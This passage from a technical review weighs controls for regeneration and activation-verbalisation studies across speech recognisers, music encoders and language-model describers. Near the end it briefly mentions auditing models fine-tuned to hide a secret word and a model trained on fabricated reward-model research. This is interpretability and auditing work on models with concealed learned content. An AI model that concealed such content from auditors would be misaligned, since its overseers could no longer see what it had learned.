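The two tasks differ, because Zhou and colleagues' classifier chose among 20 known speakers of Mandarin, while the verifier had to handle new speakers of English. But the classifier could not have achieved its result if clustering removed the voice. Yeh and Tang (2024), in *Estimating the Completeness of Discrete Speech Units*, also found substantial speaker information in quantised HuBERT features. They found information about speech sounds in the part that quantising discards too, so quantising does not neatly separate the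 words from the voice.

### Comparing the two regeneration studies

Li and colleagues found the voice almost gone from the continuous representations in a recogniser's last layer, with an EER of 48.12%. Torres and colleagues found much of it left in continuous recognition-trained features, with an EER of 8.6%. The studies differ in nearly every part of the experiment:

| | Li and colleagues | Torres and colleagues |
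|---|---|---|
| Recogniser's input | Spectrograms | HuBERT representations |
| Position of the features | Last layer before the text output | Middle of the recogniser |
| Generator's input | One frame at a time | The whole recording |
| Generator's training | L1 loss | Flow matching |
| Conversion to sound | Fixed signal processing | Trained network |
| Recordings compared | Two reconstructions | One generated, one real |
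| EER on real recordings | 3.34% | 0.5% |

The position of the features may explain a large part of the gap. The continuous features of Torres and colleagues come from the middle of a recogniser, with several more layers between them and the text. A fairer counterpart in VGG-LSTM would be the first recurrent layer, where the EER was 16.20%. HuBERT's pretraining may also matter. HuBERT was trained on 960 hours of speech without transcripts, and its representations preserve the voice almost perfectly, whereas VGG-LSTM was trained only to produce text.

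Direct probes on other recognisers also suggest that the result depends on what the layer feeds into. Zhou and colleagues identified 20 known speakers with 92.0% accuracy from the last encoder layer of a small Whisper model. *Beyond Transcription* reports 97.0% accuracy in identifying the speaker's accent from layer 22 of a larger Whisper encoder. Whisper's encoder passes its output to a separate decoder, which writes the text, so even the encoder's last layer doesn't produce the words directly.

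By contrast, *Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR* finds that in HuBERT tuned for recognition, speaker accuracy approaches chance in the deepest layers, even without any attempt to make the network forget speakers. Recognisers based on HuBERT usually compute letters directly from the top layer, as VGG-LSTM does. So Li and colleagues' finding that the voice fades towards the text output is plausible for this kind of recogniser, even if their EER overstates how much of the voice is gone.

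The generators could still account for some of the difference. To find out how much, one would have to run both on the same layers of the same recogniser and judge the results with the same verifier, retrained for each generator.

### Testing a generator on a different layer

A generator trained on one layer may fail on another even if both contain the voice. Sadok and Alameda-Pineda (2026), in *INSIDESSL*, measured this in wav2vec2 and WavLM, a similar network that also learned to cope with noise. They trained a flow-matching generator for every layer and then tested each generator on the representations of all the others. If D_ℓ is the generator trained on layer ℓ, Z_k is the representation from layer k, and M is a measure of how well the output matches the original recording x, each entry in their table is

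GCM(ℓ, k) = M(D_ℓ(Z_k), x)

GCM stands for generative compatibility matrix. GCM(3, 6), for example, measures how well a generator trained on layer 3 works on layer 6. The entries with ℓ = k are the ordinary regeneration test, in which the generator is tested on the layer it was trained on.

Many of the generators could be swapped between layers and still reproduce the content of the speech. In wav2vec2, the generators for layers 1 to 10 scored above 0.80 for content on one another's layers, but the score dropped abruptly at layer 11. WavLM had two blocks of compatible layers, 1 to 6 and 6 to 12. The blocks were less distinct for the speaker's voice, and generators transferred less well between distant layers.

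Generators trained on deep layers worked fairly well on earlier ones, but those trained on early layers failed on deep ones. Sadok and Alameda-Pineda interpret this as the network discarding acoustic detail as it goes deeper. Their linear speaker probes also did worse in deeper layers, which is consistent with this interpretation. However, Shen and colleagues' probes on single frames of wav2vec2 did best at the last layer.

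The failed transfers are weak evidence of such a loss, because a change of format would have the same effect. Suppose layer 3 represents the pitch of a voice in its first number and layer 12 represents it in its second number. A generator trained on layer 3 would get the pitch wrong on layer 12, even though layer 12 still represents it. Testing whether the pitch is still there requires a generator trained on layer 12.

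Researchers who edit a layer to remove the voice also need to train a new generator on the edited representations. If the old generator no longer reproduces the voice, the edit may only have moved the information to a part of the representation that generator doesn't use. Elazar and Goldberg had to train a new classifier for the same reason, after their adversary had failed to detect the information they were trying to remove.

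## Separating what the layer holds from what the generator adds

A generator can fail to reproduce a voice that the layer encodes, and it can also add detail that the layer lacks. A flow-matching generator learns from its training data what voices sound like, so it produces speech in a natural-sounding voice even if the layer contains nothing about the speaker. Convincing output therefore doesn't show that the detail was in the layer.

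Comparing the output with the original doesn't fully solve the problem, because the generator can also match the original by adding what is likely. Suppose half the clips in a music collection have drums. A bass plays in 90% of the clips with drums and in 10% of the others. A layer encodes whether a clip has drums but nothing further about the bass. A generator trained on this layer adds a bass to 90% of its outputs with drums and to 10% of the rest. It agrees with the original about the bass 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, so a listener might well conclude that the layer encodes the bass.

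Swapping representations between clips reveals the mistake. If the generator receives the representation of a random other clip, its output matches the original on bass only 50% of the time. If both clips have drums or both lack them, the figure stays at 82%. The layer therefore helps predict the bass only because it encodes the drums.

Regeneration began with images. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015) adjusted an image until its representation matched a given one, and Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016) trained a network to rebuild images from their representations. A network trained this way also learns what images usually look like. Today's generators are trained on far larger datasets, so they can fill in details missing from the representation much more convincingly.

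### An audit of music encoders

*How Much Audio Is Left in an Embedding?* (Glytsos and McFee, 2026) tested how much of a recording survives in the representations of four audio networks. VGGish and ConvNeXt classify sounds, CLAP matches sounds to written descriptions, and EnCodec compresses audio so that its own decoder can rebuild it.

The generator was Stable Audio Open, which normally produces audio from a text prompt. Glytsos and McFee replaced the prompt with a representation and trained a separate copy for each kind of representation, starting each copy from the same weights. They used five-second clips of songs and removed the vocals, because the generator had been trained on instrumental music and sound effects. No artist appeared in both the training and test data.

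They then compared each reconstruction with all 26,367 test clips, in the generator's internal compressed format, and checked whether the true source was the closest match. They also used MusicNN, a music-tagging network, to find the ten most likely tags for the source and for the reconstruction. Tag overlap is the share of those ten tags that the two have in common.

| Representation | Numbers per clip | Source ranked first | Source in top ten | Tag overlap |
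|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGish | about 800 | 0.4% | 2.1% | 0.733 |
| CLAP, one for the whole clip | 512 | 0.6% | 3.4% | 0.751 |
| CLAP, one per second | 2,560 | 2.4% | 9.1% | 0.771 |
| ConvNeXt, averaged over frequencies | about 13,000 | 9.4% | 20.1% | 0.799 |
| ConvNeXt, not averaged | about 89,000 | 35.2% | 53.9% | 0.812 |
| EnCodec | 96,000 | 89.4% | 91.3% | 0.847 |
| EnCodec with its own decoder | 96,000 | 100% | 100% | 0.909 |

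If a reconstruction were just generic music, it would be no more likely to resemble its source than any other clip, and the source would rank first by chance once in 26,367 searches. The source ranked first for 0.6% of reconstructions from the single CLAP embedding, about 160 times the chance rate, so the embedding must contain something specific to the recording. But in more than 99% of cases some other clip was closer to the reconstruction, so much of the detail in those reconstructions probably came from the generator.

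The tag overlap of 0.751 is much harder to interpret. Glytsos and McFee measured the similarity of 200,000 random pairs of unrelated clips in the compressed format, and most reconstructions were closer to their source than these pairs were to each other. But they did not report the tag overlap of unrelated clips or generate any music without an embedding. If tags such as "rock" or "guitar" fit a large share of the collection, two unrelated clips would already have many tags in common.

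How to interpret 0.751 depends heavily on that missing floor, the overlap between unrelated clips. EnCodec's own decoder reaches 0.909, which is a sensible ceiling. If the floor were 0.3, the CLAP reconstructions would recover 74% of the distance from floor to ceiling. If it were 0.7, they would recover only 24%. The search results support the paper's conclusion that compressed embeddings preserve something specific to the source, but supporting its conclusion that they preserve high-level musical content requires the floor. Measuring the floor would take no new training, only a comparison of the existing reconstructions with the tags of unrelated clips.

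The differences in tag overlap between representations are more informative, because every row uses the same generator design and the same clips, so the floor should be similar.

EnCodec is the positive control, since its representation certainly contains the detail. The shared generator ranks the source first 89.4% of the time, so it can reproduce fine detail when it receives it. But its average similarity to the source in the compressed format is only 0.47, compared with 0.89 for EnCodec's own decoder. Some of the low scores for CLAP and VGGish may therefore also reflect the generator's limits. EnCodec supplies 750 vectors in time order, so success with it doesn't show that the generator could extract equally fine detail from a single vector.

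### Describing a model's representations in words

Some methods use a language model, the generator, to describe in words the activations of another model, the target. The generator is usually a copy of the target, so it brings a great deal of general knowledge to the task.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether descriptions reveal anything about the target beyond the text it was given. They examined two methods. Patchscopes, which needs no training, gives the describer a prompt to complete, such as "The official currency of x", and puts the target's representation of one token in place of x. Latent interpretation tuning (LIT) trains the describer to answer questions about the target's representations of all the tokens in a text.

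The tests came from earlier studies of these methods. The target reads a phrase that refers to, say, New Zealand, and the describer has to name the currency. Other questions concern athletes, foods, products and stars. Li and colleagues added a baseline in which an ordinary copy of the model receives the phrase and the question but no representations:

| | Llama 3 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |
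| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |

The Patchscopes score is unstable: it rose from 0.38 to 0.49 on Llama 3 when the researchers ran the same jobs one after another instead of in parallel. The scoring is also generous, because Patchscopes inserts the representation into each of the describer's 32 layers in turn and is marked correct if any of the 32 attempts contains the right answer.

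LIT is not given the phrase, so its score shows that the representations convey which country the phrase is about. But the describer can link New Zealand to the dollar by itself, so the test cannot show whether the target had already made that link.

To test whether the describer could answer by recovering the input text and using its own knowledge, Li and colleagues trained another model to reconstruct the text from the representations, then gave the reconstruction and the question to an ordinary Llama 3. With the representations of all tokens, the reconstructions were nearly perfect, and the answers were right 64% of the time on average, the same as for LIT. With a single token, the reconstructions were poor, but the answers were still right about 30% of the time, compared with 38% for Patchscopes with 32 attempts.

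This inversion test shows that a describer could succeed by recovering the text and answering from its own knowledge. SIPIT's exact recovery of text from hidden states suggests the same. The test doesn't show that LIT works this way. When both used layer 15, LIT was better than inversion at naming athletes' sports (0.83 to 0.76), although the paper says inversion always won this comparison.

### When the two models have learned different facts

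A describer's knowledge is easier to detect if it differs from the target's. Li and colleagues invented 72 people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game. They trained the target, but not the describer, on biographies of these people and interviews with them. They then gave the target the words "My name is" followed by a name, and tested whether the describer could state the person's country and preferences.

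In the first version, the facts fitted the names, so Mohammad Aziz might come from Pakistan. LIT named the country correctly 72% of the time. In the second version, the researchers shuffled the facts before training the target, so Mohammad Aziz might come from China. LIT's accuracy fell to 3%, but it was 94% when they scored the same kind of descriptions against the original countries. The describer was evidently guessing the country from the name rather than reporting what the target had learned.

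Patchscopes still got 24% of the shuffled sports and 27% of the board games right. A text-only Llama 3 with 32 attempts got 19% of each right, so most of this success could come from repeated guessing among a few popular answers. A baseline should have as many attempts as the method it is compared with.

In the third version, both the names and the facts were invented, such as that Thexyx Wyryx likes a dish called Braiseroast. The target could recall between 50% and 92% of these facts, depending on the category, but LIT and Patchscopes got every answer wrong. This result is less clear than the shuffled one because the describer had never encountered the word "Braiseroast" and may have been unable to produce it. The target also may not have represented its facts about Thexyx while reading only the name.

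Li and colleagues therefore trained a describer on the same invented world, with a larger set of 200 people and at most ten possible answers per category. The table shows average accuracy over the six categories:

| Target trained on the invented facts? | Describer trained on the invented facts? | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes, but about other people | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| No | Yes | 0.27 | 0.37 |

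The target in the second row had never learned any of these facts, so the correct answers must have come from the describer's knowledge or from guessing.

The first row is ambiguous because the describer, which had not learned about the people in this test, may have read some facts from the target or guessed among the few possible answers. A linear probe on the target's representations averaged 0.25, about the same as LIT. This is weak evidence that the representations contained the facts, since there were only 40 test people and no reported majority baseline. Li and colleagues conclude that a describer may need the same knowledge as the target. Their shuffled test supports the narrower conclusion that these describers' output often reflects their own knowledge when it conflicts with the target's.

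### Which controls newer methods report

The studies that proposed several further methods in late 2025 and 2026 report some of the necessary controls but rarely all. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained describers on a wider range of questions than LIT used. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) acknowledges that such describers are hard to evaluate because they may reconstruct the surrounding text and answer from that.

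In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), a describer writes a text without seeing the question, and another model then answers from that text. Readers can check whether the text contains the answer. If the text mentions only New Zealand and the answer is the dollar, the second model must have added the dollar.

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) also describe a representation without being given a question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a describer together with a second model that turns the description back into a representation. The describer gets a higher reward the closer the rebuilt representation is to the original.

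Successful reconstruction doesn't show that a description is true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that the second model only needs enough information to identify the representation. An experiment described in *how robust are natural language autoencoders* started training from deliberately bad guesses, such as saying that a baking recipe is about dogs. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, reports that the resulting autoencoder reconstructed representations nearly as well as a normal one, although judges found about a tenth as many of its claims plausible.

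Ordinary NLAs also produce many false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that wasn't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than specific details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. They could check only claims about the text this way, not claims about the model's reasoning.

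Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a language model with the full text would probably do well on their tests, which they use only to compare NLAs with each other. Bazzani and Mossing ran a text-only baseline in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). They asked Qwen3-8B to infer a blogger's age group, the period of a book or a writer's native language, from either the text or NLA descriptions of a few tokens. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, Qwen3-8B did better with the descriptions than with the text.

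The descriptions thus included something that Qwen didn't report from the text. But Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, did much better than Qwen, so the text contained the clues. The describer had also received training that the text-only Qwen had not, which may explain part of its advantage.

Results are less favourable when the question is why a model behaves as it does. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether three tools that read activations help predict how editing a prompt changes a model's behaviour. None improved on a predictor that had only the transcript. The same kinds of tools did help identify what narrow fine-tuning had taught a model.

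Denamganaï gave a language model judge the NLA description of a conversation and asked it to rank a true account of the conversation above false ones that differed in one or two claims. As a baseline, he shuffled the descriptions among conversations. The correctly matched descriptions closed only 12% of the gap between this baseline and a perfect ranking for one target model, and about 25% for another. When the judge had the transcript, it closed 92% to 100% of the gap. Other readers could often tell which conversation a description belonged to, so the descriptions did depend on the representations, but the judge could not reliably use them to tell true details from similar false ones.

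*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) also swaps representations, to test whether its ranking of candidate concepts changes. A related check keeps the text the same and changes the model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied describers to models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without outputting it. Although the describers had not trained on these models, they named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. In one example, three fine-tuned models processed the same text but the descriptions differed, which recovering the text cannot explain.

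An audit by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues would benefit from the same check. They trained an NLA on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned from fabricated research about flaws in reward models, which score answers during training. The descriptions sometimes named the fabricated study, even for neutral prompts. But the describer started as a copy of the same model, so it had also learned about the study.

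Which copy the information came from matters for a claim about a particular layer, but it hardly matters to an auditor who wants to know what the model has learned. There is some evidence that the layer contributed, because NLAs trained on a later layer did not mention reward models. A more direct test would be to apply the describer to an ordinary Haiku 3.5 that reads the same prompts.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) builds stories and marketplace scenes from templates, so the researchers know which facts the target has read by any position. If a description includes a fact the target hasn't reached yet, that fact must be a guess. Such data can also provide a positive control, because some positions should certainly contain the fact.

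### Five controls for a generator

Controls 1 to 3 test whether a detail in the output came from somewhere other than the layer. Controls 4 and 5 test whether a detail is missing because of the generator. All five should use the same measure as the main test and allow the same number of attempts.

1. Feed the generator the representation of a different input, and score the output against the original input. If the score barely falls, the generator's knowledge, or whatever the inputs have in common, explains most of it. If the score falls a lot, the representation contributes something. Swapping in an input that matches the original in related properties, like the clips with drums, shows whether the contribution is specific to the detail in question.

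2. Generate with no representation. If the output scores as well as before, the main test is no evidence that the layer holds the detail. A low score means little if the generator has never had a blank input in training, because it may simply produce noise. It is therefore better to train a second copy on blank inputs, which learns to make the best general guess.

3. Answer from the input alone. For descriptions in words, this means giving a comparable language model the text and the question. If it does as well as the describer, the test cannot show that the description adds anything to the text. If the describer does better, it may be conveying something that the target computed or learned, provided the text-only model had similar training and knowledge. Running the same text through a target that has learned different facts is a stricter test, because the description should change with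 the target. This control doesn't help to decide whether a layer preserves a voice or an instrument, since the input always contains it.

4. Use a layer that certainly holds the detail. If the generator fails there too, its failure on another layer says nothing about that layer. If it succeeds, a failure elsewhere is better evidence of absence, especially if both layers supply a similar amount of data in a similar form.

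5. Enlarge the generator, and repeat controls 1 and 2 with the larger version. If the main score rises but the control scores don't, the smaller generator was missing information in the layer. If they all rise together, the larger generator may only be guessing better. If nothing changes, as in the speech experiments with a generator three times as large, the limit may be in the layer, but it may also be in the training data or the measure.
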